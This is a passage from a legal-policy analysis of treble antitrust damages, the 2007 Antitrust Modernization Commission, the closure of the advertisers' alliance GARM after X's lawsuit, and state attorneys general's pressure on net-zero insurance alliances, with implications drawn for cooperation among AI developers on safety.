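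Nobody knows how many cartels escape detection. Douglas Ginsburg, then the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, testified in 1986 that the authorities caught at most one in ten. Robert Lande, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, cited that figure to the Commission but admitted that when he had asked Ginsburg for its basis, Ginsburg couldn't remember.

Lande's main argument at the hearing was that treble damages are less than three times the harm a cartel causes. *Five Myths About Antitrust Damages* (Lande, 2006) also called the belief that damages are trebled a myth. When a cartel raises prices, some customers buy less or go without, and courts award nothing for that loss. Lande cited an estimate by Easterbrook that this loss averages almost half the overcharge. By that estimate, a cartel that overcharges customers by $100 million causes about $150 million in total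 harm, so trebled damages of $300 million are only twice the harm.

Plaintiffs also almost never receive interest for the years before judgment. If a cartel lasts seven years and the judgment comes four years after it ends, a dollar lost midway through the cartel would have grown to about $1.50 over the seven and a half years before judgment, at 5.5 percent interest. The two corrections together reduce the multiplier from 3 to about 1.3. Lande listed six more, including the higher prices that firms outside a cartel can charge while it lasts, and concluded that the true multiplier is about one. Elhauge (2008) came to the same conclusion.

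This calculation suits a long, secret cartel better than an open agreement. If buyers sue as soon as an agreement begins and win four years later, adjusting for interest alone lowers the multiplier only from 3 to about 2.4. Lande's argument also assumes that the defendants did wrong. When a court mistakenly condemns a lawful agreement, the extra damages do not correspond to any hidden harm.

### Which violations to treble

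Easterbrook wanted to distinguish violations that firms can conceal from those they can't. He thought three was probably the lowest workable multiplier for the first kind, and that any change for the second should be downward. His example of conduct that can't be concealed was Microsoft's promotion of its web browser, Internet Explorer, which everyone could see, so the only question was whether it was lawful.

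The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, both of which represent companies, asked the Commission to confine trebling to per se violations. Abbott Lipsky, a defence lawyer and former Justice Department official, wanted to end trebling for agreements among competitors that had a plausible competitive justification.

Easterbrook's distinction would probably favour a safety agreement that its members had announced publicly, but Lipsky's test might not. Lipsky took his test from a recent decision against two record companies that had agreed not to discount or advertise their older Three Tenors albums while they launched a new one. A commissioner asked whether those companies would still have owed treble damages under his proposal, and he said yes, because they had no justification that a court could accept. Since *Professional Engineers*, courts have not accepted the danger of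 competition as a justification. Developers who defended a pause only on grounds of safety could therefore have remained liable for treble damages under Lipsky's proposal, even though it was meant to protect cooperation.

The Commission rejected all these distinctions in *Civil and Criminal Remedies*, a chapter of its 2007 report. It said that an open joint venture can be a disguised cartel. Harry Reasoner, a trial lawyer, had made a similar point about Easterbrook's example, saying that Microsoft "did a lot of stuff they didn't talk about." The Commission also said that the line between the per se rule and the rule of reason is unclear, so the parties would spend time and money arguing over which multiplier applied. Its third reason was that conduct judged under the rule of reason can do as much harm as price fixing. Lande feared that without trebling few people would sue over such conduct,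 since these cases are hard to win.

That last argument applies even to agreements everyone knows about, because someone still has to pay for a long lawsuit that may fail, and trebling helps make the risk worthwhile. This is a good reason for some multiplier, though not obviously for three. If plaintiffs could prove two-thirds of open violations, the formula would give a multiplier of one and a half.

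The Antitrust Modernization Commission also considered leaving the decision to judges. Its *Request for Public Comment* (2006) invited views on letting a judge limit an award to actual loss after considering factors such as whether the defendants had acted openly and whether they had formed a joint venture. This would have been the most flexible option but probably the least useful to a firm deciding whether to cooperate, because the firm would learn which multiplier applied only after it had lost. The Commission expected longer trials, inconsistent rulings and plaintiffs seeking out generous courts. Easterbrook, asked about a version that left the question to juries, wanted a fixed number even if it was the wrong one, because people can settle cases when they know the stakes.

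The Commission recommended no change to trebling in any kind of case. Three of its twelve members partly disagreed. Deborah Garza, who chaired it, and Dennis Carlton, an economist, would have lowered the multiplier for open conduct. John Warden, joined by Garza, would have required clear and convincing evidence that the defendant's conduct was clearly unlawful before a court could treble damages.

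### What the witnesses had seen

The Commission reported that it had received "no actual cases or evidence of systematic overdeterrence". That finding is the strongest official evidence against the view that antitrust remedies deter cooperation among competitors.

Stephen Susman, who had represented both plaintiffs and defendants for nearly forty years, testified that nobody had offered even an anecdote about a company that gave up something beneficial, or settled a frivolous claim, because of treble damages. Lloyd Constantine, who had worked for New York State and then in private practice, said he had never seen a substantial business project die because of antitrust concerns of any kind. David Boies, another trial lawyer, said he knew of no significant instance in 115 years. Davis (2007) found a "surprising consensus" among those who testified that the law deterred too little rather than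 too much.

Lipsky was the exception, and Warden asked him what evidence he had that antitrust law had stopped useful joint ventures. Lipsky cited his experience advising them. The Justice Department had just spent three years investigating a publicly announced venture before deciding not to sue. In another case, it took six months to tell a trade association that it had no objection to a project. Lipsky said such delays discouraged experiments. But both examples concern slow officials and unclear law rather than damages, and the first venture went ahead. Even the best examples from the most sympathetic witness are therefore weak evidence that antitrust remedies deter joint ventures.

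Susman also made a point for the other side, apparently without meaning to. He said trebling is useful to a lawyer who advises companies because the words treble damages and class actions scare clients into adopting a compliance programme, which should eliminate any possibility of "collusion or talking to competitors". Talking to competitors is often lawful, so advice of this kind would prevent lawful cooperation as well as cartels, and nobody would record what it had prevented.

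Most of the witnesses were poorly placed to notice such losses. They knew companies mainly through lawsuits, and a company that drops a proposal on its lawyer's advice is never sued over it. Their testimony makes it unlikely that treble damages were stopping many valuable projects that managers badly wanted, but it is weaker evidence about projects that nobody in the company wanted enough to complain about losing.

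Commissioner Debra Valentine got a more revealing answer when she asked the first panel where ending trebling would do the least damage if Congress had to end it in one area.

| Witness | First choice |
|---|---|
| Lipsky | Open joint ventures |
| Lande | Open joint ventures |
| Boies | Class actions that follow a criminal conviction or guilty plea |
| Susman | Claims by indirect purchasers |
| Edward Cavanagh, a law professor | Claims by indirect purchasers |

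Lande had argued harder than anyone for higher penalties. Boies named open joint ventures as his second choice, if the members disclosed everything relevant to the venture's legality, including their reasons for it. So three of the five, two of them firm defenders of trebling, were willing to consider relief for open cooperation. They doubted relief was necessary but thought it would do little harm.

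### Claim reduction, contribution and Congress

The Commission was much more critical of the rules on sharing liability, which it called "fundamentally unfair." It recommended claim reduction, under which a settlement would reduce the claim against the remaining defendants by the settling firm's share of the trebled damages or the amount it paid, whichever was greater. It also recommended contribution among defendants who did not settle. Courts would normally calculate the shares from sales.

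The Commission illustrated the plan with three companies that fix prices and cause $100 million in losses. Company A has 50 percent of the market, B has 30 percent and C has 20 percent. A settles for $80 million, and B and C lose at trial.

| | Existing law | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| B and C owe together | $220 million | $150 million |
| C's final cost if the plaintiffs collect everything from C | $220 million | $60 million, after C recovers $90 million from B |
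| Plaintiffs' total recovery, with A's settlement | $300 million | $230 million |

The plaintiffs lose $70 million because they settled with A for less than its $150 million share. In the earlier example, where three of four equal firms had settled for $50 million each, the last firm would owe $375 million under this plan instead of $1,350 million, so it would have no reason to race the others to a settlement. But B and C in the Commission's example would still each be liable for the whole $150 million, so if C went bankrupt, B would have to pay C's part too.

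Easterbrook opposed contribution. He argued that a cartel collapses if even one member expects to lose by joining, and that the chance of being the last defendant makes this more likely. The same reasoning applies to a lawful agreement that needs every member. He also pointed to the federal law on cleaning up toxic waste, which lets polluters claim contribution from one another. He said polluters now spend more fighting over their shares than over whether they are liable. He thought claim reduction was much cheaper because no money passes between defendants.

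Reasoner worried that claim reduction would delay settlements. He said the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had offered $750 million to settle investors' claims over the collapse of the energy company Enron. The investors' lawyers refused, he said, because a court might later assign most of the blame to Andersen and so reduce what the banks owed.

The Commission accepted that there would be fewer settlements but expected little loss of deterrence, partly because companies seem not to think about joint liability until someone sues them. Sanford Litvack, a commissioner who had practised law for 46 years, including time as a company's in-house lawyer, had never heard anyone ask about it beforehand. Don Hibner, a defence lawyer who favoured reform, had never met anyone who was deterred by the lack of contribution. If they were right, the rule that did much to raise the universities' later settlements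 has little effect on whether firms join an agreement.

They were talking mostly about price fixing, though. Another commissioner, Bobby Burchfield, pointed out that sales managers often fix prices without consulting anyone. Senior executives considering a more debatable agreement almost always ask a lawyer, who tells them about joint liability. An AI safety agreement would be one of these more debatable agreements. Even then, Litvack said, executives don't work out what treble damages might cost. They ask whether the plan is all right, the lawyer gives an uncertain answer, and they make a business decision.

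Garza and the Commission's vice-chair, Jonathan Yarowsky, presented the report to the House Antitrust Task Force (2007) on 8 May. Congress did not have to act to keep treble damages, but claim reduction and contribution required a statute. The Commission had supplied a draft, but Congress never passed such a statute. Some on the plaintiffs' side opposed the plan. The American Antitrust Institute (2007), which campaigns for stronger enforcement, said that a late version of the Commission's proposals would "gut the private enforcement of the antitrust laws".

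Business groups have continued to challenge treble damages. The U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform (2021) counted roughly ten private federal antitrust cases for every government case, and argued that automatic trebling encourages weak suits and forces companies to settle them. That ratio does not show how many of the private cases are weak.

### What plaintiffs recover

If trebling forced defendants to overpay, plaintiffs should often recover more than they lost. Susman said he had won a client more than actual damages only once, and had never represented a defendant who settled for more than actual damages. Three bodies of research provide broader evidence.

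In the 1980s, researchers at Georgetown University collected records of more than two thousand private suits filed in five federal districts between 1973 and 1983. Steven Salop and Lawrence White published an economic analysis of them in 1986. Competitors and dealers brought many of the suits. Because the researchers did not select only successful cases, their sample is the best of the three for judging complaints about weak suits. But most of the suits settled, and the records seldom show whether a defendant settled because the claim was good or because defending against it was expensive.

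In a 2008 study, Lande and Joshua Davis selected forty large private cases that had succeeded since 1990. The plaintiffs recovered at least $18 billion in total. This shows that private suits can take large sums from violators, but not how often they do, because Lande and Davis deliberately left out suits that failed.

In 2015, John Connor and Lande compared settlements with independent estimates of the overcharge for the 71 cartels discovered between 1990 and 2014 for which they could find both. The victims of only 14 cartels recovered their single damages or more, and the victims of seven of those recovered more than double. The median recovery was 37 percent of single damages. The average was 66 percent, or 19 percent when Connor and Lande gave more weight to cartels with larger sales.

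These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that cartels routinely pay too much, and the realtors' settlements, at less than half of the untrebled verdict, fit the same pattern. Trebling may still have raised the settlements. A settlement at 37 percent of single damages is about 12 percent of treble damages, and without trebling the plaintiffs might have had to accept far less. Susman thought that the threat of trebling mainly helped plaintiffs with good claims settle for closer to their actual loss. Connor and Lande's results also depend on estimates of the overcharges, which are always open to dispute.

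This research can't show whether treble damages prevent lawful cooperation. All three samples include only cases that someone brought, and the two later ones are mostly cartel cases. A lawful safety project that companies abandoned because of what a suit might cost would not appear in any of them. Low average recoveries from cartels would also do little to reassure a firm that thinks it has done nothing wrong, since it would regard any payment as too much.

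A better test would compare how often firms cooperate before and after a change in the damages rule. Congress had made such a change for joint research in 1984. Warden asked Lande whether limiting damages there had led to more violations, as Lande's argument implied. Lande had never studied it and suggested that the Commission pay for someone to do so.

### Whether courts compensate for heavy damages

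In 1986 the law professor Stephen Calkins described "equilibrating tendencies" in antitrust law. He argued that judges who think the penalty too severe for a doubtful case cannot reduce it, because trebling is automatic, but they can make liability harder to prove by restricting who may sue, demanding more evidence before trial, or narrowing the list of violations. His argument makes it harder to separate the remedies explanation from the substantive one.

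Much of what the courts have done since the 1970s fits this account. In 1977 the Supreme Court began to require antitrust injury, and it later tightened the rules on which injured parties can sue. In 1986 it helped defendants win without a trial when the evidence of a conspiracy is ambiguous. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, decided a month after the Commission reported, it required plaintiffs to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement before they can begin discovery. Jonathan Jacobson, a commissioner, said that Calkins's point was the one argument about treble damages that troubled him.

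The witnesses disagreed about the cause. Cavanagh thought judges were reacting more to the length and expense of antitrust cases than to trebling. *Twombly* supports him, since the Court worried that discovery costs would push defendants to settle weak claims. Lipsky credited better economics, which had persuaded judges that many practices they once condemned were harmless or useful. He thought the law would have changed whatever the remedies were. Lande accepted that trebling might have influenced judges, but said they were compensating for a penalty that was not really treble.

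Congress also adjusts the law by granting exemptions. Lipsky observed that industries facing treble damages ask for them, and he gave the universities' financial aid exemption as an example. Cavanagh considered this a sensible way to deal with hard cases. Lipsky thought it corrosive because relief depended on an industry's success in Congress and not on general principles.

If Calkins is right, detrebling would help cooperating firms less than it first appears to, because courts might gradually make it easier for plaintiffs to win. In the earlier example of five AI developers, limiting damages to actual loss reduced the cost of losing at trial from $2,810 million to $810 million. If the plaintiffs' chance of winning at trial then rose from 5 percent to about 17 percent, with everything else the same, the developer's expected cost would return to its original level. But AI developers would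 probably get a reform confined to one kind of agreement, and courts are unlikely to react so strongly or so quickly to such a narrow change.

His argument also does not explain well why courts reject the safety defence, the rule that matters most to a safety agreement. Courts still reject it after decades of making antitrust cases harder to bring, and the Supreme Court rejected it in *Professional Engineers*, where no damages were at stake.

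## The advertisers' alliance that closed days after being sued

The universities and the realtors could afford years in court, but the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) closed in August 2024, within three days of a lawsuit over its work. No judge had yet considered whether that work was lawful.

The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), a trade body based in Belgium, created GARM in 2019 after a gunman used Facebook to livestream his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Several well-known brands had also found their advertisements next to terrorist propaganda and child pornography. The founding members included Adidas, Mars, Mastercard, Procter & Gamble and Unilever, according to Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026). Advertising agencies, media companies and social media platforms also belonged to GARM.

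Members drafted standards in working groups, and the whole membership voted on them. One, the Brand Safety Floor, listed kinds of content that no advertiser should support. Another, the Adjacency Standards Framework, dealt with advertisements that appeared near such content. According to WFA, the share of advertisements appearing with harmful content fell from about 6 percent when GARM began to 1.7 percent in 2023, though the platforms' own efforts may explain some of the drop.

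WFA always described the standards as voluntary. Its *About GARM* said that members could adopt, change or reject them, that GARM never punished anyone for doing so, and that GARM had no part in deciding where a member spent its money. This mattered legally because section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply to companies that each decide alone. But rivals who write a standard together may still expect one another to follow it. *Stop Hate for Profit*, an academic study of two campaigns involving advertisers, treated GARM as an attempt to use advertisers' spending to influence how platforms moderate content.

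### The lawsuit and the closure

X Corp. runs the social network formerly called Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022. On 6 August 2024 it sued WFA and several large advertisers in federal court in Texas. According to MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*, X alleged that at least 18 GARM members had stopped advertising on Twitter in the last two months of 2022 and that dozens more had cut back substantially. X argued that advertisers should have decided separately whether to buy its advertising space, but had used GARM to withhold billions of dollars together. It asked for treble damages and an injunction.

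The first companies X sued were Mars, CVS Health, Unilever and the Danish energy company Ørsted. X dropped Unilever that October after the two reached an agreement, and later added others, including Nestlé, Lego, Shell and Pinterest. The video platform Rumble brought a similar suit against WFA at the same time as X. JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company's antitrust lawsuit* reported that Judge Jane Boyle, who also heard X's case, later dismissed Rumble's because it had no connection to her district in Texas.

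WFA's chief executive, Stephan Loerke, told members on 8 August that GARM would stop work. He wrote that GARM was a non-profit with limited resources, and that WFA would stay open and fight the suit, according to Fortune (2024). In a public statement the next day, WFA (2024) said that "recent allegations" misrepresenting GARM's purpose had distracted GARM and significantly drained its finances. WFA did not mention X or the lawsuit in that statement.

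### The ruling and the appeal

Boyle dismissed X's case on 26 March 2026, almost twenty months after it began. She released Ørsted and some other companies' foreign divisions because her court had no jurisdiction over them, which left X free to sue them elsewhere. She permanently dismissed the claims against WFA and the remaining defendants.

In a typical unlawful boycott, a group of firms cuts a rival off from suppliers or customers. Boyle ruled that X had not described such a boycott, even if the advertisers had acted together. She wrote that they had "merely decided that they would not buy from X". X had not alleged that they meant to help another social network take over the market, or that they had tried to stop anyone else from advertising on X. She concluded that X had not alleged an antitrust injury.

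X appealed in April. On 29 July it settled with WFA, which had already won, and WFA promised not to restart GARM or form anything like it (WFA, 2026). Neither side disclosed the other terms (Jacobs, *X settles with advertising group after accusing it of coordinating a boycott*). The appeal continued against ten advertisers. In early November they asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal, arguing that X had sued only because it lost customers to competitors after Musk bought the company (Perlman, 2026, *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*).

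The U.S. Justice Department supported X in an August brief, arguing that Boyle had got antitrust injury wrong, according to Koenig (2026), in *DOJ Backs X Corp.'s 5th Circ. Advertiser Boycott Appeal*. In *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, the law professor John Yun (2026) argued that when members of a trade association bargain jointly with a trading partner, they harm that partner directly. He cited *Professional Engineers* as an example.

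The American Antitrust Institute supported neither side, but thought Boyle had treated two separate questions as one. Its *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* said a court considering antitrust injury should assume that the defendants broke the law and ask whether the plaintiff's loss came from the resulting reduction in competition. X has a good claim to antitrust injury under that test, since a seller that loses sales to a buyers' boycott loses them because buyers have stopped competing. The institute took no position on the other question, whether this boycott harmed competition at all.

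The advertisers could therefore lose on antitrust injury and still win the case, because they had also argued that X could not name anyone who had agreed to anything, or say when or where. They can return to that argument if the appeals court revives the suit, but they will face discovery if that argument fails.

### What a complaint must contain

That argument relies on the test for complaints that the Supreme Court set in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Telephone and internet customers had sued the large regional telephone companies, alleging that the companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territory. The customers had no direct evidence of an agreement. They pointed out that none of the companies was seriously competing in the others' markets, and that the head of one had said entering a neighbour's territory might be a good way to make "a quick dollar" but would not be right.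 As *Pleading Antitrust Conspiracy in Post Twombly World* recounts, the trial judge dismissed the complaint because companies can behave alike without an agreement.

An appeals court revived the case, but the Supreme Court ended it, holding that a complaint must contain enough facts, assumed to be true, to make an agreement plausible and not merely conceivable. A plaintiff doesn't have to prove the agreement at this stage or show that it is more likely than not. But alleging parallel behaviour and calling it a "conspiracy" is not enough if each firm had its own reasons to act as it did.

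The Court worried about discovery costs because the case was so large. The customers wanted to represent at least 90 percent of American subscribers to local telephone or high-speed internet service, and to examine seven years of records at some of the country's largest companies. Without a stricter test, the Court said, the expense of discovery would "push cost-conscious defendants to settle even anemic cases". It doubted that trial judges could control discovery once it began. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought they could, and that the companies should at least have had to answer the accusation. His objection has some force in antitrust cases, because the evidence of a secret agreement is usually in the defendants' files.

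*Twombly* would protect AI developers less if their safety agreement were public. A plaintiff could attach a signed and published pacing agreement to the complaint, so the court would not need to infer that it existed. The developers could still argue at the outset that the plaintiff had not plausibly alleged harm to competition, but the plaintiff would not have to allege such harm if the per se rule applied. The most useful protection against discovery therefore works best for firms that have put nothing in writing, which gives lawyers another reason to advise against a written agreement.

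### What a defence costs

Companies rarely publish what they spend defending antitrust cases, so good figures are scarce. In *Twombly* the Court cited a judge's 1999 memorandum that put discovery at up to 90 percent of litigation costs when the parties use it heavily. The best detailed figures come from *Where the Money Goes* (2012), by Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They examined 57 cases in which eight very large companies had to hand over electronic documents. The median cost of doing so was $1.8 million, and the highest was $27 million. Nearly three-quarters of the spending went to having lawyers read the documents before release.

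Not all of those cases were antitrust cases. The figures are also old and leave out depositions, expert economists, written arguments and trial, so defending a large antitrust case would usually cost much more in total. Software now does some of the reading, but companies keep far more messages than they did in 2012. The $30 million defence bill in the earlier example of five developers is plausible for a case that gets most of the way to trial, but it is still an assumption.

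A defendant can spend a great deal even if it wins before full discovery begins. By late July 2025, when X responded to the advertisers' joint motion to dismiss, the court's record already had 196 numbered entries (X Corp., *Plaintiff X Corporation's Response to Defendants' Joint Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). WFA, Shell, Lego, Nestlé and Ørsted had also filed separate motions, according to papers listed by Law360. X had asked for some discovery in the meantime, and four of the defendants had opposed it in writing. Although the defendants won, they must pay their own lawyers for this work.

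Besides adding to legal fees, discovery would require AI developers to hand over internal messages about the dangers of their own models, and plaintiffs in other cases would want to see them. A court can keep such documents confidential, but some usually become public if the case goes to trial.

### Why the alliance closed

GARM closed before any ruling, which seems to fit the remedies explanation. Some lawyers thought at once that the suit was weak. For example, *Why Elon Musk's and X's Lawsuit Against Companies Who Have Stopped Advertising* (Justia, 2024) doubts that X's allegations amounted to an antitrust violation. A judge agreed a year and a half after GARM closed.

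But a Congressional inquiry had begun long before the lawsuit. In May 2023, Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed documents from GARM and WFA, saying they appeared to help their members collude (House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Subpoenas GARM and WFA for Documents and Communications* (2023)). In July 2024, the committee published a report accusing GARM of organising advertisers against media it disliked. The committee's Democrats replied that the majority had quoted documents selectively and written its report for "an audience of one: Elon Musk" (House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Delusion of Collusion*). About a week before GARM closed, the committee sent letters to 40 of its members, according to Barrett Media's *World Federation of Advertisers to Discontinue GARM Ad Buying Standards* (2024).

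WFA's own words point to both causes. A three-day-old suit could not have significantly drained anyone's finances, so most of the drain must have come earlier, probably from fifteen months of dealing with the committee. WFA had also used the phrase "recent allegations" before, in *About GARM*, for the committee's accusations. But WFA wrote that page after a hearing on 10 July and ended it by saying that GARM would continue. Within a month it had changed its mind. The lawsuit is the most obvious new event in that month, though the letters to members were also sent then.

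A congressional committee cannot award damages. If responding to the committee's demands used up much of GARM's money, that expense helped close GARM, and Congress could not reduce it by amending the Clayton Act.

The FTC later brought a case against advertising agencies, alleging that they had used GARM and an American trade association to agree on a common brand-safety floor. The case came too late to have caused the closure, but it makes the substantive explanation more credible. The FTC's *Dentsu Complaint* argued that agencies would otherwise have competed to offer advertisers better and cheaper brand-safety tools. According to Proskauer, a law firm, it quoted an official of the American association as saying that on safety, agencies "have to put competition aside". The floor at first covered uncontroversial matters such as piracy and spam, and the members added misinformation in June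 2022.

The FTC's argument would matter to AI developers even if X loses its appeal. Like the Supreme Court in *Professional Engineers*, the FTC treats safety as something firms should compete to provide. Developers who agreed on a minimum standard for releasing models could face the same objection, especially if the standard later expanded to cover political content. The objection would be weaker if each developer was free to exceed or ignore the standard, though GARM's members said they had that freedom too.

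Political hostility is harder to separate from the other factors, as it is with the climate alliances that state attorneys general have pursued. Cato Institute's *Judge Tosses Musk's Antitrust Suit Against Departing X Advertisers* described a campaign by Musk and his allies in government against advertising boycotts of X. It said that the FTC and two states had investigated Media Matters, a non-profit critic of conservative media, and that judges had blocked the state investigations partly because they seemed retaliatory. A company that sells consumer goods to people of every political opinion has reason to leave such a fight, regardless of the damages it might face.

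### Small bodies and large members

Unlike GARM, WFA fought until it won, and ten advertisers were still fighting after more than two years. They did so although X claimed to have lost billions and each of them could in principle have to pay the whole trebled amount. Unilever is the exception, and its reasons are not public. The others behaved roughly as one would expect of firms that are confident about the law. Their resistance counts against the idea that large companies give in as soon as they are threatened with treble damages, at least when they think the claim is weak.

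A small body faces a different problem, because it may be unable to afford its defence. Suppose that a joint body has $2 million and is sued for damages of $1 billion before trebling. The plaintiffs have a 5 percent chance of winning, but defending the suit would cost the body $5 million. One of its members, a company with billions in profits, would also spend $5 million on its own defence and might have to pay the whole judgment.

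| | Joint body | Large member |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of defence | $5 million, more than it has | $5 million |
| Expected cost of a trebled judgment | At most $100,000 | $150 million |
| Expected cost of an untrebled judgment | At most $100,000 | $50 million |

Ending treble damages would not help the organisation, because it can lose only the $2 million it has. Legal fees would use up that money before a ruling, even if the organisation were certain to win. The member can easily pay its lawyers but worries about the judgment. Ending treble damages would therefore help persuade large companies to join, but the first lawsuit could still force the organisation to close.

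GARM's members could have prevented that. Procter & Gamble or Mars could easily have paid for its entire defence, so "limited resources" meant that no member rich enough to pay was willing to. Perhaps each hoped that another would, or the standards were not worth much to them, since a brand can write its own and hire a firm to check where its advertisements appear. Supporting GARM would also have drawn more attention from Congress, and continued membership might have given X more to complain about. In *The End Of GARM Is A Reset, Not A Setback*, Arielle Garcia of Check My Ads, a group that campaigns for changes in online advertising, attributed the closure to WFA's leaders giving in to pressure from Musk.

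Closing GARM did not end the lawsuit, because X was suing over events in 2022. WFA still had to pay its own lawyers until the settlement. The closure saved the cost of running GARM and removed the risk of new claims about its current work, but it cannot have saved much of the cost of defending against the existing claims.

Like Mars, the largest AI developers can pay for years of litigation. Their main worry should be a judgment, or a settlement forced by joint liability. The organisations through which they cooperate are more exposed to the cost of litigation, as GARM was. One such organisation is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on safety. Its members could easily fund its defence, but they might not. A written promise to do so, made before any dispute, would protect it better than their wealth does.

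Independent testing organisations may be the weakest point in an AI safety agreement. If developers agreed to pause based on a shared auditor's findings, a plaintiff could sue the auditor as a participant. Unless the developers had agreed to cover its costs, the auditor might withdraw within days, just as GARM closed days after being sued. The pause would then end even if no developer feared treble damages. A developer that already regretted the agreement would have little reason to rescue the auditor and could blame the lawsuit for ending the pause.

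## State attorneys general and the climate alliances

A state attorney general can sue over an agreement among competitors even when the state has lost nothing, whereas X Corp. had to claim that it had lost money before it could sue the advertisers. An attorney general can also demand documents before deciding whether to sue. Since 2023, a group of Republican attorneys general has used these powers against insurers and fund managers that had joined their competitors in promising to help cut greenhouse gas emissions to net zero by 2050.

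### What states can do without federal consent

In 1976 Congress created the *parens patriae* suit, which a state brings on behalf of its residents, partly because consumers who had each lost a few dollars rarely sued. These suits do not require class certification, so defendants cannot raise the objections that the five universities have made to it. In price-fixing cases, the state can prove the total loss with statistical estimates, without showing what each resident paid.

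The state can add claims for its own purchases. Its antitrust law may also provide for civil penalties, which do not depend on anyone's loss.

In *Illinois Brick v. Illinois* (1977), the Supreme Court limited federal antitrust damages to direct purchasers. Illinois claimed that manufacturers of concrete blocks had fixed prices and that taxpayers had paid the overcharge. But the manufacturers had sold the blocks to masonry contractors, who worked for general contractors on buildings for the state and hundreds of local governments, so only the masonry contractors could claim damages. The Court had ruled in 1968 that defendants cannot reduce a direct purchaser's damages by showing that the purchaser passed the overcharge on. If later buyers could also sue, defendants might pay twice for the same loss, and courts would have to trace each overcharge through several sales. The same limit applies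 when an attorney general sues for residents under federal law.

Many states then passed "repealer" laws, which let indirect purchasers recover damages under state law. Courts in some other states reached the same result by interpreting existing law. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that federal antitrust law does not override these state rules. More than thirty states now allow such claims in some form. Some treble the damages automatically, while others let the court decide whether to do so.

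Suppose manufacturers overcharge distributors by $100 million, and the distributors pass $70 million of it on to consumers. If 40 percent of that $70 million falls on consumers in states that allow indirect claims, those consumers have lost $28 million. The distributors can claim $300 million under federal law, and those consumers can claim up to $84 million more if their states treble damages. The manufacturers could therefore owe $384 million for $100 million of harm.

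People who pay an AI developer for a subscription are direct purchasers, so *Illinois Brick* would not stop a state from suing on their behalf over a pacing agreement. It could be an obstacle only when a state sues on behalf of people who use a model through another company's product.

States can also keep their antitrust cases in the courts they choose. When related suits are pending in several federal districts, a panel of judges can send them to one court for the stages before trial. Congress had long exempted the federal government's antitrust suits from this procedure, and the State Antitrust Enforcement Venue Act of 2021, which became law in December 2022, exempted the states' suits too. The panel had moved Texas's case against Google over online advertising to New York, and it sent the case back after the law passed. Defendants can still ask the judge in the chosen court to transfer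 a case for convenience. But a company sued by both states and consumers may have to go through discovery in two courts, where the judges may rule differently.

Federal officials can oppose a state's suit but cannot withdraw it. In 2025 the Trump administration sued Michigan to block its planned climate suit against oil companies, but a court dismissed the federal case, according to Chemical Processing's *Court Dismisses Antitrust Claims in Climate Change Lawsuit*. Michigan sued in January 2026, alleging that BP, Chevron, Exxon, Shell and their trade association had conspired since 1979 to hold back renewable energy. The state hired three outside law firms that would earn fees only if they won money. The Justice Department filed a brief supporting the companies.

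Judge Jane Beckering dismissed the case that September. Michigan had asked for treble damages for itself and its residents, but most residents had bought their energy indirectly, as A&O Shearman's *Michigan Court Dismisses Energy Antitrust Suit For Lack Of Standing* (2026) explains. Beckering also thought that too many other things had affected energy prices since 1979 for the state to blame the alleged conspiracy. She ruled that higher insurance premiums and delays to electric cars were not antitrust injuries, according to Mondaq's *Michigan's Novel Antitrust Climate Suit Against Energy Companies Dismissed*. The limits on who can recover damages gave the companies a defence that federal disapproval alone could not have given them.

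These powers raise the chance that companies will be sued if they enter an agreement. If each of fifty attorneys general independently had a 2 percent chance of suing, the chance that at least one would sue would be about 64 percent. But attorneys general of the same political party often sue together, so the actual chance depends mainly on whether either political party dislikes the agreement.

### The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance

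Eight European insurers, among them Allianz, AXA, Munich Re, Swiss Re and Zurich, founded the UN-convened Net-Zero Insurance Alliance in 2021, according to Intelligent Insurer. By early 2023 it had 30 members, which collected about 15 percent of the world's insurance premiums (Sheehan, 2023, *Munich Re quits Net-Zero Insurance Alliance*). Members promised to cut the emissions associated with the customers they insured to net zero by 2050 and to press their most polluting clients to change. In January 2023 the alliance published a protocol for setting targets, and members had until the end of July to announce their first ones.

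Munich Re, the world's largest reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), left on 31 March. Its chief executive, Joachim Wenning, said that insurers had few opportunities to pursue these goals together "without exposing ourselves to material antitrust risks", and that the company would do better alone (Munich Re, 2023). It kept its own climate targets, including a 29 percent cut in emissions linked to its investments by the end of 2025. No company was then known to have faced an antitrust suit over such policies, according to Changemakr's *Insurer quits climate alliance, citing legal fears*.

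On 15 May, 23 attorneys general wrote to the alliance's members, demanding documents and warning that their commitments appeared to break federal and state antitrust laws. The protocol included an antitrust disclaimer, but the attorneys general called such disclaimers "of course, meaningless", because what counted was what the members had agreed (Kentucky Attorney General, 2023).

| Date in 2023 | What happened | Total departures |
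|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Munich Re left | 1 |
| By mid-May | Zurich and Hannover Re left | 3 |
| 15 May | The attorneys general sent their letter | 3 |
| 22 May | Swiss Re left | 4 |
| 30 May | The latest count included Mapfre, Grupo Catalana Occidente and MS&AD | 14 |

Three members had left in the six weeks before the letter, and eleven left in the fifteen days after it. One new insurer had joined in the meantime, so 17 remained, according to Dyson (2023). Swiss Re gave no reason for leaving and, like Munich Re, said its own climate strategy was unchanged. In July the alliance stopped requiring members to set targets. The UN's environment programme closed it in April 2024 and replaced it with a discussion forum.

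No court ruled on whether the alliance was lawful. S&P Global reported at the time that federal enforcers had not taken a position when the members left. The states did not sue the alliance, but in September 2023 the Tennessee Attorney General (2023) and others sent a similar warning to the members of a separate net-zero alliance for financial service providers.

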